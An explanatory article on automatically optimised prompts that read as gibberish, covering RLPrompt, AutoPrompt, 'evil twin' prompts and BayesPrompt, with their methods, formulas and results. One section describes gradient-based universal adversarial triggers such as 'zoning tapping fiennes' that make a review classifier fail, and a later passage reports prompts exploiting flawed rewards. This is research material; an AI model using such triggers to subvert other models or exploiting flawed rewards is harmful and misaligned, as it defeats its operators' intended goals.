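# Optimised prompts that read as gibberish, and what they show about how language models use instructions

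## What is a prompt, and what does it mean to optimise one?

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a language model to get a particular kind of output. Most prompts are ordinary questions and requests. Researchers have also used computers to search for prompts, scoring candidate strings by the output they lead to, and the highest-scoring string is often one that no person would write. For example, *RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to find the prompt "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". When this string comes before a negative customer review, the language model GPT-2-xl tends to rewrite the review as a positive one. The aim is to turn a sentence like "The food is disgusting" into something like "The food is delicious".

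An optimised prompt is any prompt that such a search produces. It is also a gibberish prompt if it consists of real words and word pieces but a person cannot read it as a sentence. Research papers often call this an "autoprompt".

### Tokens and prediction

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that most English tokens correspond roughly to words, while the twelve German words in the title of an Einstein paper break into 27 tokens. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and GPT-2's has about 50,000. Many tokens include the space before a word and others do not, so a string that a computer assembles from them can be oddly spaced. For example, the prompt that Deng and colleagues found for the opposite task, making reviews negative, reads "Fixed RemovedChanged Prevent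 outcomes", where "Removed" and "Changed" are separate tokens.

A model assigns a probability to every token that could come next after a given sequence of tokens. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the words "So long and thanks for". A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Models that work this way are called left-to-right models, and they include GPT-2 and the models behind most current chatbots.

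Many tasks fit this format. To classify a sentence as positive or negative, Jurafsky and Martin suggest giving the model the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and choosing "positive" or "negative" according to which is more probable as the next token.

Masked models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, learn to fill a blank using the words on both sides of it. People do not normally use these models to write text, but can use them to classify it. To classify a review, Deng and colleagues gave RoBERTa the review, then the prompt, then a blank, and compared the probabilities it assigned to "great" and "terrible" in the blank. Much of the early work on optimised prompts used masked models in this way, with prompts of only a few tokens.

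### Changing the prompt and leaving the model alone

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. One way to adapt a model to a task is to train it further, which changes the weights. The other is to freeze the model, which means leaving its weights unchanged, and change only the prompt, the text it is given. A prompt affects the model's calculations only while it is part of the input. The frozen model whose output the prompt is meant to change is called the task model.

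Optimising a prompt means searching for the text that makes a frozen task model do best on some measure. Deng and colleagues define the problem for prompts of a fixed length as finding, among all strings of that many tokens, the one whose output earns the highest score. For classification, the score reflects whether the model picks the right label. For rewriting reviews, the score adds together how positive the result is and how much of the original content it keeps.

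With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token prompts. No program can try them all, so search methods try a small, promising part. In its basic form, the score depends only on the output, so a clear instruction and a string of gibberish that lead to the same output get the same score.

Search over raw tokens is no longer the usual way to optimise a prompt. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a more recent trend of using a language model as the optimiser. In one such method, the optimising model receives earlier instructions with their scores and proposes new ones, usually in ordinary language. The survey describes the short strings produced by earlier searches as often hard to interpret.

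### Base models and instruction-tuned models

GPT-2 and RoBERTa are base models, which means they were trained only to predict text. A base model has no particular tendency to obey a request, because many things can follow a request in ordinary text. Jurafsky and Martin give two examples of failures from early work with GPT models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. Given "Translate to French: The small dog", it continued the sentence in English, writing that the dog crossed the road.

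Instruction tuning deals with this by training the base model further on many instructions paired with suitable responses. The model still predicts one token at a time, but the likely continuation of a request is now a response to it. Developers of current chat models usually add two more stages, one that trains the model towards responses people prefer and one that rewards correct answers to problems with checkable solutions.

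How much a result about gibberish prompts can show depends on whether the model is a base model or an instruction-tuned one. Base models have no special training to follow instructions, so if a gibberish prompt did better than a plain instruction, the result would be harder to explain on an instruction-tuned model than on a base model.

### Prompts made of tokens and soft prompts

Searching over tokens is awkward because there is no halfway point between two tokens, such as "Compare" and "either". A program therefore cannot improve a prompt by a series of small adjustments. Soft prompts avoid this problem by using vectors of numbers instead of tokens.

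A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that is often hundreds or thousands of entries long. The rest of the network works on these vectors. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors that a program places in front of the embedded input and adjusts directly. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained soft prompts by gradient descent, the gradual error correction that also trains the model itself, but adjusted only the prompt. They used T5, a family of models that encode a whole input before generating an output. On a set of eight language understanding tasks, soft prompts for the largest version, with 11 billion parameters, matched the results of retraining the full model. A soft prompt of five vectors for that model contains 20,480 trainable numbers.

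*Prompt Waywardness* (2021) sets out the contrast formally. Each position in a token prompt must hold one of the vectors in the model's fixed table of embeddings, whereas a position in a soft prompt can hold any vector of the right length. Researchers can translate a soft prompt into words by taking the nearest token to each vector, but the result may not mean much. Lester and colleagues found that when they started training from the embeddings of the answer labels, those labels usually remained the nearest tokens at the end. Beyond that, they did not find their soft prompts interpretable.

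Soft prompts are still used. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) applies them in reinforcement learning, and its vectors can start as the embeddings of a written prompt and then be trained freely. The main limits of soft prompts are that training one normally requires access to the model's internals, and that the result is of little use on other models, which have different embeddings. A prompt made of tokens is plain text, so anyone can inspect it and paste it into another system.

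A soft prompt was never text, so it is not very surprising that it is unreadable. Gibberish prompts are odder because every token in them comes from the vocabulary the model uses for ordinary sentences, and only the combination is strange.

### Measuring how strange a prompt is

Perplexity puts a number on that strangeness. It measures how surprising a string is to a particular model. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* defines it as the inverse of the probability that the model gives to the whole string, adjusted for length by taking the Nth root, where N is the number of tokens:

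perplexity = (1 / probability of the string)^(1/N)

Suppose a string has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.1 and the second, given the first, a probability of 0.001. The probability of the string is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The inverse is 10,000, and because there are two tokens, we take the square root to get a perplexity of 100. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 100 equally likely tokens at each step. Fluent text has low perplexity because each word makes the next one easier to guess.

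Deng and colleagues used a GPT-2 model to measure the perplexity of their prompts for rewriting reviews. The unrestricted search produced prompts with an average perplexity of about 254,000, though this varied greatly between prompts. When they limited the search to tokens to which GPT-2 assigned a high probability at each step, the average fell to 82.1, and one of the resulting prompts was "I love my life (". A model that assigned equal probability to all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 50,000 on any string, so a perplexity of 254,000 means that GPT-2 assigned the prompt's tokens a lower probability, on average, than a uniform random guess would.

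Perplexity depends on both the string and the model, and scores from models with different vocabularies are not comparable. It also does not measure how well a prompt works. Measuring that requires evaluating the model's output.

### Measuring whether two prompts do the same thing

Two prompts can look nothing alike and still lead to the same output. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. The procedure is to take a first prompt, have the model generate a number of continuations from it, and then calculate how probable each of those continuations is under the first prompt and under the second. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

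KL divergence = average of log(probability under prompt 1 / probability under prompt 2)

A continuation with a probability of 0.2 under the first prompt and 0.1 under the second contributes log(0.2/0.1) = log 2, or about 0.69. A continuation that is more likely under the second prompt contributes a negative amount, but the true average over all possible continuations is never below zero. It equals zero only if the two prompts give every continuation the same probability.

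Suppose only two continuations are possible. The first has the probabilities just given, and the second has a probability of 0.8 under the first prompt and 0.9 under the second. Weighting each continuation's contribution by its probability under the first prompt gives an average of 0.2 × 0.69 − 0.8 × 0.12, or about 0.04, so these two prompts are close. Starting from the second prompt instead gives a slightly different number.

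Melamed and colleagues had Vicuna-7B, an instruction-tuned model, write 100 responses to an ordinary prompt, and then searched for another string that made those same responses as likely as possible. This minimises the estimated KL divergence, because the probabilities under the original prompt do not change during the search. They called the resulting garbled strings "evil twins". For "Name two ways to aerate soil." the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a KL divergence of 3.7. They also showed the 100 responses to GPT-4 and asked it to guess the prompt. Its guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", is far more readable but had a KL divergence of 19.4.

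These figures cover whole responses, so small differences at each token add up. For a response of 100 tokens, a divergence of 19.4 means that each token is on average about 1.2 times as likely under the original prompt as under the guess. The comparison favoured the search, which worked directly on the quantity being measured, while GPT-4 did not. GPT-4's guess also drops the word "two" and adds a garden, which probably increased its divergence. Even so, the unreadable string is the closer substitute for the original instruction by this measure.

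### The puzzle

There is now less practical reason to look for such strings, because language models respond well to plain requests. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) calls the early goal of replacing hand-written prompts with ones found by search somewhat obsolete. It also notes that relatively little work has tried to characterise the strings themselves. Researchers still dispute what these strings show about language models.

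If an unreadable string can work as an instruction, one possible explanation is that the model does not use instructions as people do. A person needs the words to form a request, but a model may need only tokens that make the desired output more likely. Deng and colleagues leaned towards this view, writing that prompting "may not follow human language patterns".

The other possibility is that the strings have more meaning than they appear to. The soil prompt contains the English words "aerate", "soil" and "ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two". Together these words preserve most of the original request, and Vicuna's training text may well have included enough Hungarian for the model to recognise "két". The case is weaker for "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", although two of its five tokens concern comparison, which is at least related to producing a second version of a review.

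Both explanations could be true at once, and each could matter more for some prompts and models than for others. To tell them apart, researchers need to test which tokens in the strings matter and whether their meaning contributes to the effect. They also need to test ordinary instructions, because a model that can use a prompt without grammar might still depend on grammar when it is present.

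## How does reinforcement learning find a gibberish prompt, and how well does it work?

Researchers found gibberish prompts before they used reinforcement learning to search for them. The first methods used the model's gradients, and some of the earliest prompts came from attempts to make models fail.

### Early searches with gradients

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short strings that would make a model give a wrong answer whatever the rest of the input was. One target was a small neural network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. When they put "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive reviews, the network's accuracy on those reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%.

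Their search starts from a dummy string such as "the the the" and changes it one token at a time. The program attaches the string to a batch of reviews, runs the model and measures the loss, a number that is low when the model gives the answer the attacker wants. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would change if the numbers in a token's embedding moved slightly. With the gradient, the program can estimate the effect of swapping in any other token:

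estimated change in loss = (new token's embedding − current token's embedding) · gradient

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. This takes little enough computation that the program can do it for the whole vocabulary. The estimate is reliable only for small moves, and swapping one token for another is usually a large move, so the program keeps several promising candidates for each position and measures their actual loss.

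This procedure does not favour readable strings. Wallace and colleagues also barred the search from using words that express an opinion, because it would otherwise return words like "amazing", which change the answer for an obvious reason. That ban is partly why "zoning tapping fiennes" looks strange.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a similar search to make the right answer more likely. The search starts with a row of blanks, uses the gradient to list the 10 or 100 most promising tokens for one position, runs the model with each and keeps the best. It produced the prompt "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" for judging film reviews with RoBERTa. The prompt goes between the review and the blank that the model fills. RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly with this prompt, and 85.2% with the hand-written prompt "this movie was".

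The two prompts in that comparison also used different label words. The hand-written version asked the model to choose between "terrible" and "fantastic", while AutoPrompt searched for its label words and could use several for each class, including "marvelous" and the fragment "philanthrop". Going from one label word per class to three raised RoBERTa's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, so the label words may explain much of AutoPrompt's lead.

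On a test of completing factual statements, BERT's first choice was also right more often with AutoPrompt's prompts (43.3%) than with hand-written ones (31.1%). AutoPrompt's prompt for the position an athlete plays was "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive". It is ungrammatical, but most of its words come from sport.

AutoPrompt needs labelled examples and access to the model's gradients, and Shin and colleagues described the search as sometimes brittle. *Revisiting Automated Prompting* (2023) found that AutoPrompt did not consistently beat simple hand-written prompts across various tasks, and that its performance depended heavily on how much data was available.

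### How RLPrompt writes a prompt

RLPrompt, the method of Deng and colleagues, trains a second model to write the prompt rather than editing the prompt directly. The training needs only the task model's output, not its gradients, so in principle it also works on models that a company offers only as an online service.

The formal objective is to find

the prompt p in V^T that maximises R(y(p, x))

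where V is the vocabulary, T is the number of tokens in the prompt, x is an input such as a review, y(p, x) is the task model's output and R is the reward. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and T = 5, V^T contains about 3.2 × 10²³ strings. RLPrompt replaces the search over strings with a search over θ, the weights of a small network:

the weights θ that maximise R(y(p, x)), where p is drawn from π_θ

Here π_θ is the policy, which gives the probability of each possible next token given the prompt so far. Unlike tokens, the policy's weights θ can change gradually.

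Training repeats these steps:

1. A frozen copy of distilGPT-2, a small language model with 82 million parameters, processes the prompt written so far. A small trainable network just before its output layer alters the result, and the output layer turns this into a probability for every possible next token.
2. The program draws a token from these probabilities and adds it to the prompt. It continues until the prompt has the required length.
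3. The program places the prompt beside an input and runs the task model on both.
4. A reward function scores the task model's output.
5. The learning algorithm uses the score to adjust the small network. The weights of distilGPT-2 and the task model stay as they were.

When training ends, the program picks the most probable token at each position, which gives one fixed prompt. Anyone can then use the prompt as plain text, without the small network.

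In the classification experiments, a search for a five-token prompt ran for 12,000 steps and tried 16 prompts at each step, so it scored at most 192,000 prompts, fewer than one in 10¹⁸ of those possible. With RoBERTa-large as the task model, this took about four hours on a single graphics card. The search can find good prompts quickly, but it tests too few to establish that any of them is the best.

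### Learning from a score that comes at the end

The reward is a single number that arrives only after the last token, so it doesn't show which of the five tokens helped. RLPrompt handles this with a form of soft Q-learning that Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021) developed for text in *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data*.

A language model computes a raw score for every token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Guo and colleagues treat each score as a Q-value, an estimate of the reward that the finished text will earn if it continues with that token. The usual conversion then gives the policy:

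probability of a token = exp(Q of that token) / sum of exp(Q) over all tokens

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with Q-values of 2 and 1. Since exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. The policy usually picks the better token but still picks the other fairly often. The method is called "soft" because it rewards the policy for staying somewhat random as well as for scoring well, so that it does not settle on the first prompt that works.

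For the last token of a prompt, the Q-value should equal the reward. If a prompt ending in the first token earns 3 when its Q-value was 2, the mismatch is 1, and the program adjusts the network to make that token more likely. For earlier tokens, the program uses the same final reward as its target, corrected for the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Every position therefore learns from a reward that the task model's output earned. In older forms of Q-learning, each position learns from the network's own estimate for the next position, and errors in those estimates can build up.

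Guo and colleagues had already used this method to train a model to write prompts that steered distilGPT-2 towards topics such as science. They rewarded the model when the resulting text was fluent and on topic, and noted that the prompts themselves did not have to be readable.

### Making rewards comparable

The reward for rewriting reviews is the sum of two scores. A separate model scores content by comparing the meaning of the original and rewritten sentences, and a separate classifier scores sentiment by estimating how positive or negative the rewritten sentence is.

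Some reviews are much easier to rewrite than others, because changing a word or two is enough. On an easy review, even a poor prompt can earn more than a good prompt earns on a hard one. Deng and colleagues therefore compare each prompt only with the other prompts that the program tried on the same input, using a z-score:

z-score = (reward − mean reward for that input) / standard deviation of rewards for that input

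In these experiments the program tried four prompts on each review. Suppose their rewards are 80, 84, 88 and 92 on an easy review and 20, 24, 28 and 32 on a hard one. The mean is 86 for the easy review and 26 for the hard one, and the standard deviation is about 4.5 for both. The best prompt for each review gets a z-score of about 1.3 and the worst gets about −1.3, so the difficulty of the review no longer affects the scores.

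When Deng and colleagues left out this step, training easily collapsed until they retuned the scale of the rewards, and even then the results were worse and varied more between runs.

### Scoring a classification prompt

The reward for classification depends on the gap between the probability of the correct label and the probability of its strongest rival:

Gap = P(correct label) − highest P among the other labels

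A positive gap means that the model chose the right label. The reward multiplies the gap by one of two constants:

reward = 200 × Gap if the answer is right

reward = 180 × Gap if the answer is wrong

If the model gives "great" a probability of 0.6 and "terrible" 0.4 for a positive review, the gap is 0.2 and the reward is 40. If the probabilities are reversed, the gap is −0.2 and the reward is −36.

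Deng and colleagues call this a piecewise reward because it follows different rules for right and wrong answers. They designed it to discourage prompts that make one label very likely whatever the review says, as the strings of Wallace and colleagues do. If the reward were just the probability of the correct label, the policy might find such a prompt, which would earn high rewards on half of the examples without distinguishing good reviews from bad ones.

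For instance, suppose a prompt leads to a probability of 0.9 for "great" and 0.1 for "terrible" on every review. Its reward is 160 on a positive review and −144 on a negative one, an average of 8. If another prompt leads to a probability of 0.7 for the correct word and 0.3 for the other on both reviews, its reward is 80 on each, so training strongly favours the second prompt.

The protection is limited, however, because the two constants are close together and the reward does not jump when an answer changes from wrong to right. A prompt that gets both reviews right by only 0.52 to 0.48 earns an average of 8, the same as the prompt that always favours "great". Even so, the piecewise reward led to strong prompts more consistently than a reward without the piecewise part when Deng and colleagues ran each variant five times, using a smaller version of RoBERTa on film reviews and news stories.

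### Results on classification

The main classification test used RoBERTa-large, a masked model with 355 million parameters, on seven datasets. The task was to sort reviews into positive and negative in four of them, rate reviews on a five-point scale in two, and sort news stories by topic in one. For each dataset, RLPrompt trained on 16 labelled examples per class and used another 16 per class to choose between the resulting prompts.

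The table shows the percentage of correct answers on SST-2 (film reviews) and AG's News (news stories), and the average over all seven datasets.

| Method | SST-2 | AG's News | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLPrompt, five tokens | 92.5 | 80.2 | 75.8 |
| RLPrompt, two tokens | 90.3 | 76.8 | 74.4 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 85.9 | 74.9 | 72.2 |
| Retraining the model (fine-tuning) | 80.6 | 84.9 | 69.5 |
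| Soft prompt | 73.8 | 82.6 | 69.2 |
| Short hand-written prompt | 82.8 | 76.9 | 68.6 |
| Full written instructions | 89.0 | 54.8 | 66.7 |
| AutoPrompt | 75.0 | 65.7 | 56.7 |

The average for written instructions is the mean of the seven results that Deng and colleagues list. Their paper gives the average as 58.5, which does not match those results.

Five-token prompts beat both the short hand-written prompts and the full instructions on every dataset. The next-best average, 74.7, came from a method that combined ordinary tokens with 50 soft ones. Fine-tuning beat the five-token prompts on two of the seven datasets. It also had the highest average on four further datasets, some of which had many more classes and so more training examples.

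Optimised prompts kept their lead over hand-written prompts when the label words changed. On SST-2, five-token optimised prompts scored between 91.2 and 92.8 across three pairs of label words, while the hand-written prompt scored between 76.8 and 82.8.

The comparison between gibberish and English in these figures is unfair, because the gibberish prompts came from a search through as many as 192,000 candidates, guided by labelled examples, while the hand-written prompts had no such tuning. A better comparison is with GrIPS, which edits written instructions and keeps the best-scoring version. It averaged 69.4, higher than the unedited instructions but well below RLPrompt. GrIPS tries far fewer strings, though, which may partly explain the difference.

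The prompts also vary in how strange they are. The five-token prompt for SST-2 was "AgentMediaGradeOfficials Grade", but the two-token prompt was "VERY Absolutely". The prompt goes directly before the blank, so the second one makes the model complete a phrase like "VERY Absolutely great". Deng and colleagues then built their own prompts from words that often appeared in the learned ones. "Absolutely" alone scored 91.7 on SST-2, less than one point below the average for the five-token prompts. "Absolutely terrible" and "Absolutely great" are normal English, so on this dataset a readable prompt was almost as effective as the gibberish. A person asked to write a prompt for classifying reviews would probably not think of using a single adverb, so it took a search to find it.

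Other prompts are harder to explain. "imentariesariesaryary" reached 80% on AG's News, where the hand-written prompt, "News:", scored 76.9.

### Results on rewriting reviews

For rewriting, the task model was GPT-2-xl, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and the prompts again had five tokens. The test used 500 positive and 500 negative Yelp reviews.

Deng and colleagues scored each rewritten review for content, style (whether it had the intended sentiment) and fluency. The fluency score applies to the review, not the prompt. The joint score multiplies the three scores for each sentence and averages the results, so a rewrite must do well on all three to score highly. The last column is the geometric mean of the three overall scores, which is less strict because it doesn't require the same rewrite to do well on all three.

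| Prompt | Content | Style | Fluency | Joint score | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 94.8 | 97.6 | 33.6 | 70.2 |
| Five random tokens | 39.6 | 93.8 | 97.8 | 34.7 | 71.3 |
| Hand-written | 64.2 | 91.5 | 93.2 | 53.4 | 81.8 |
| RLPrompt | 72.1 | 94.2 | 89.5 | 61.4 | 84.7 |
| RLPrompt, fluent prompts only | 52.4 | 96.2 | 94.6 | 46.7 | 78.1 |

Random tokens scored only about one point more than no prompt at all, so the particular tokens matter. This rules out the idea that any gibberish will work, for example by disturbing the model in some useful way.

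GPT-2-xl scored 94.8 for style even with no prompt, probably because, for every method, the program generated 32 candidate outputs for each review and kept the one with the highest reward. At least one of the 32 usually had the right sentiment. It was harder to get an output that still resembled the original review through selection alone, and the prompts differed most in how well they achieved this. In this experiment, a good prompt helped mainly by keeping GPT-2-xl on the subject of the review it was supposed to rewrite.

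These scores are partly circular, because the measure of content was also part of the reward that the search optimised. As a separate check, Deng and colleagues had five graduate students rate 100 outputs per method on a five-point scale. RLPrompt's outputs scored 4.63 overall, compared with 4.49 for those from the hand-written prompts. They scored higher on content and sentiment and slightly lower on fluency. Agreement between the raters was only fair, so the ratings support a small advantage at most.

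The figure for hand-written prompts is also an average over three prompts that performed very differently. Deng and colleagues report in their appendix that the best of them had a joint score of 62.3, slightly above RLPrompt's average of 61.4. Writing those three prompts and testing them would therefore have done as well as the search. RLPrompt was more consistent, however, with a standard deviation of 2.2 across its three sets of prompts, compared with 7.9 across the hand-written ones.

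### Forcing the prompt to be readable

The last row of the table comes from the restricted search, in which Deng and colleagues let the policy choose only from the 20 tokens to which GPT-2 gave the highest probability at each position. This restriction cut the prompts' average perplexity from about 254,000 to 82.1.

The fluent prompts produced rewritten reviews with slightly better style and fluency, but the content score fell from 72.1 to 52.4, the joint score from 61.4 to 46.7, and the geometric mean from 84.7 to 78.1. Prompts from the restricted search still did clearly better than random tokens.

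The search did worse when it had to produce fluent text, which Deng and colleagues treat as evidence that models use prompts differently from people. The result could also have other explanations. One is that the restricted search had far fewer prompts to choose from. With 20 choices at each of five positions, there are at most 3.2 million possible prompts, compared with 3.2 × 10²³ without the restriction. Another is that the tokens GPT-2 assigns high probability at the start of a text are those that open ordinary sentences, and five of them are rarely enough for a request. The prompt "I love my life (", for example, is fluent and positive but doesn't indicate that there is a sentence to rewrite. That fits the scores, which were high for sentiment and low for content.

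The hand-written prompts, which are readable, scored 53.4 on average, higher than the fluent prompts from the search. So better readable prompts existed for this task, but the restricted search did not find them.

### Do the results show that models ignore human language?

Deng and colleagues published a summary the year after their paper, in which they replaced the cautious "may not follow human language patterns" with the heading "Optimal Prompts Don't Follow Human Language". They also reported that the prompts keep some of their effect on other models, which makes it less likely that the prompts depend on a quirk of a single model.

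RLPrompt's search tried only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so there is no evidence that the best strings it found are optimal. The results show that a prompt can work well without being readable, but not that readable prompts are worse, since "Absolutely" and the best hand-written rewriting prompt did about as well as the unreadable ones.

The choice of models also limits the conclusion. RoBERTa and GPT-2 are base models, so a polite and complete instruction unsurprisingly had no special advantage over other strings. Both models are also very small by current standards, and Deng and colleagues noted that they had not tried the method on models as large as GPT-3.

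The prompts also had less to specify than most instructions do. They were two to five tokens long and sat next to an input that already contained most of the relevant information. In the classification tests, the model only had to choose between a few label words, and the prompt's role was to make the right one a more likely continuation. A request such as "Name two ways to aerate soil" has to specify the whole task, so results from these short prompts do not necessarily apply to requests like it.

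Later researchers have tried to keep RLPrompt's performance while making its prompts easier to read. *Hard Prompts Made Interpretable* (2024) argues that RLPrompt's way of building its policy can lead to unnatural and less effective prompts. It proposes a different randomness bonus that lets the policy rule out unpromising tokens completely. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) describes RLPrompt as the best existing optimiser for token prompts that is not tied to templates or grammar. It adds the prompt's perplexity to the training objective to try to make the prompts more readable.

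Newer optimisers that use a language model to propose instructions often produce readable prompts without such a penalty. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) applied one of them, GEPA, to tasks with flawed reward functions that a model could exploit without doing what the designers wanted. The resulting prompts described the exploits clearly enough that the researchers could delete those passages and keep the legitimate improvements. GEPA was optimising a reward, as RLPrompt does, so optimising a reward does not by itself lead to gibberish.

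## Why does the search end in gibberish and not in plain English?

These searches score a prompt only by the output it produces, so the score doesn't favour readable strings. Whether a search ends in gibberish or plain English therefore depends on how many high-scoring strings of each kind there are and on how the search moves from one string to the next.

### Counting the strings

Only a tiny share of the 3 × 10²³ possible five-token strings are readable. Nobody knows the exact number, so this illustration uses invented figures of 10¹⁴ readable strings out of 10²³, or one in a billion. There would be that many readable strings if about 630 tokens made sense at each of the five positions. RLPrompt scored at most 192,000 prompts in a run, and a program that picked that many strings at random would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of trying at least one readable string.

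A larger group of strings also contains more extreme scores. Suppose that every string's score is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, whether or not the string is readable. The highest of n draws lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean:

all strings: √(2 × ln 10²³) ≈ 10.3

readable strings: √(2 × ln 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.0

The formula slightly overstates both figures, which should be nearer 10.0 and 7.7. Either way, the best string would almost certainly be gibberish, even though readability has no effect on the scores in this example.

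Real scores are not independent, because strings that share tokens tend to have similar scores. A search that changes one token at a time relies on this. Readable strings may also score higher on average, because the model learned from readable text and a readable prompt can name the task. In the illustration, if readable strings scored about 2.3 standard deviations higher on average, that would cancel out the advantage gibberish has from being more numerous. The counting argument therefore shows that gibberish would score highest if readability made no difference, but not that it has to in practice.

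In one setting, readability made almost no difference. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Strings from the Library of Babel*, looked for good separators, the short strings between an input and its label, such as "Answer:". They generated 160 candidates at random and kept the one that worked best on 64 labelled examples. Across nine classification datasets and eight models, half of them instruction-tuned, separators made of random tokens performed within about 0.5% of random phrases written by a language model. On average, a randomly drawn separator had a more than 40% chance of beating the human-written one.

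However, each of these prompts also contained a solved example, which already showed the model what to do. Random tokens hardly helped when Deng and colleagues used them as the whole prompt for rewriting reviews.

### The missing prior

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that gibberish appears because the usual objective leaves something out. Their task is to start from an answer and find a prompt that leads to it. The usual search minimises this cost:

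cost = −log P(answer | prompt)

P(answer | prompt) is the probability the model assigns to the answer after reading the prompt. Many unrelated strings can make this probability high, and the objective does not distinguish between them.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for working back from an effect to its probable cause, includes a second factor:

P(prompt | answer) is proportional to P(answer | prompt) × P(prompt)

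P(prompt) is called the prior. It is the probability of the prompt before we take the answer into account, and a language model can supply it because it assigns a probability to any string. Taking logarithms gives a new cost to minimise:

cost = −log P(answer | prompt) − log P(prompt)

The following costs are invented, but they show how the second term can change the result:

| Prompt | −log P(answer given prompt) | −log P(prompt) | Total |
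|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 1 | 120 | 121 |
| Readable | 4 | 30 | 34 |

The gibberish prompt does better under the first objective because it makes the answer about 20 times (e³) as likely as the readable prompt does. The readable prompt does much better under the second objective. If both prompts are ten tokens long, the gibberish prompt has a perplexity of about 163,000, compared with about 20 for the readable one.

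The prior matters less when the prompt has to produce many answers, because each answer adds a penalty, while the prompt's own penalty is counted only once. With 40 answers that each have the penalties in the table, the total is 160 for the gibberish prompt and 190 for the readable one, so the search picks gibberish again. With a prior, the search can still end in gibberish, but only if the gibberish prompt fits the answers much better than a readable one does.

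### How BayesPrompt searches

Nando Tezoh and colleagues do not look for the single cheapest prompt. They draw prompts at random, aiming to draw each one as often as its probability given the answer would suggest. To do this they use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which makes small random edits and accepts or rejects each one:

1. A model trained on reversed text writes a first question. Its training examples are question–answer pairs with the tokens in reverse order, so it can begin with a reversed answer and write a question backwards.
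2. The program picks a type of edit. It replaces one or two tokens with a probability of 0.6, inserts a token with a probability of 0.2 or deletes one with a probability of 0.2. A language model supplies any new token, based on the words to one side of it.
3. The program accepts the edited prompt with a probability given by the rule below. Otherwise it keeps the old prompt.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times and returns the last prompt.

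The acceptance rule is:

probability of accepting = min(1, [P(answer, new) × Q(old | new)] / [P(answer, old) × Q(new | old)])

P(answer, new) is the new prompt's P(answer | prompt) × P(prompt), and Q(new | old) is the chance of proposing the new prompt from the old one. If the two Q values are equal, the program always accepts an edit that raises this product. It accepts an edit that lowers the product's natural log by 2 with a probability of e⁻², or about 0.14. Accepting some such edits lets it move on from a prompt that no single edit would improve.

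Two other papers use closely related methods. *Textual Bayes* also applies Metropolis–Hastings to prompts, with a language model proposing the changes. *BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026) used the same two-part objective a month before BayesPrompt appeared.

### Does adding the prior produce readable prompts?

The test of BayesPrompt used 371 pairs of factual questions and answers. The task model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model that Nando Tezoh and colleagues had trained further on similar pairs. They compared their sampler with three older kinds of search:

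- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses gradients to suggest token swaps, much as AutoPrompt does.
- GCG-Reg is GCG with the prior added to its cost.
- GD-PEZ adjusts embeddings by gradient descent and repeatedly moves them to the nearest real tokens.

Each older search was run twice, starting once from random tokens and once from a question written by the reversed-text model. The table compares the resulting prompts with the original human questions. Confidence is P(answer | prompt) and fluency is P(prompt). The paper reports both as graphs of their distributions, so the table compares them in words.

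| Method | Start | Confidence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Random tokens | Well above human questions | Far below |
| GCG | Reversed-text model | Well above | Improved, but still far below |
| GCG-Reg | Random tokens | Close | Far below |
| GCG-Reg | Reversed-text model | Noticeably below | Much closer, with some gap |
| GD-PEZ | Random tokens | Close | Far below |
| GD-PEZ | Reversed-text model | Close | Improved, but still far below |
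| BayesPrompt sampler | Reversed-text model | Slightly below | Closest |

GCG-Reg, which adds the prior to GCG, still returned gibberish when the search started from random tokens. For the answer "Roger Federer", it returned "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel". The sampler found far more fluent prompts with similar confidence. GCG-Reg probably missed them because swapping one token does little for fluency while its neighbours are still random.

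The starting text made a large difference. GCG-Reg came fairly close to the sampler when it also started with a question from the reversed-text model. Nando Tezoh and colleagues report no results for their sampler from a random start, so the test does not show how much of its success came from the acceptance rule and how much from the fluent starting question.

A language model also judged which method's question was most likely to lead to the answer. The sampler won 329 of the 371 comparisons, GD-PEZ won 23, GCG 13 and GCG-Reg 6. These results overstate the sampler's lead, because the older methods' questions came from random starts and the judge was told to consider naturalness and non-English characters.

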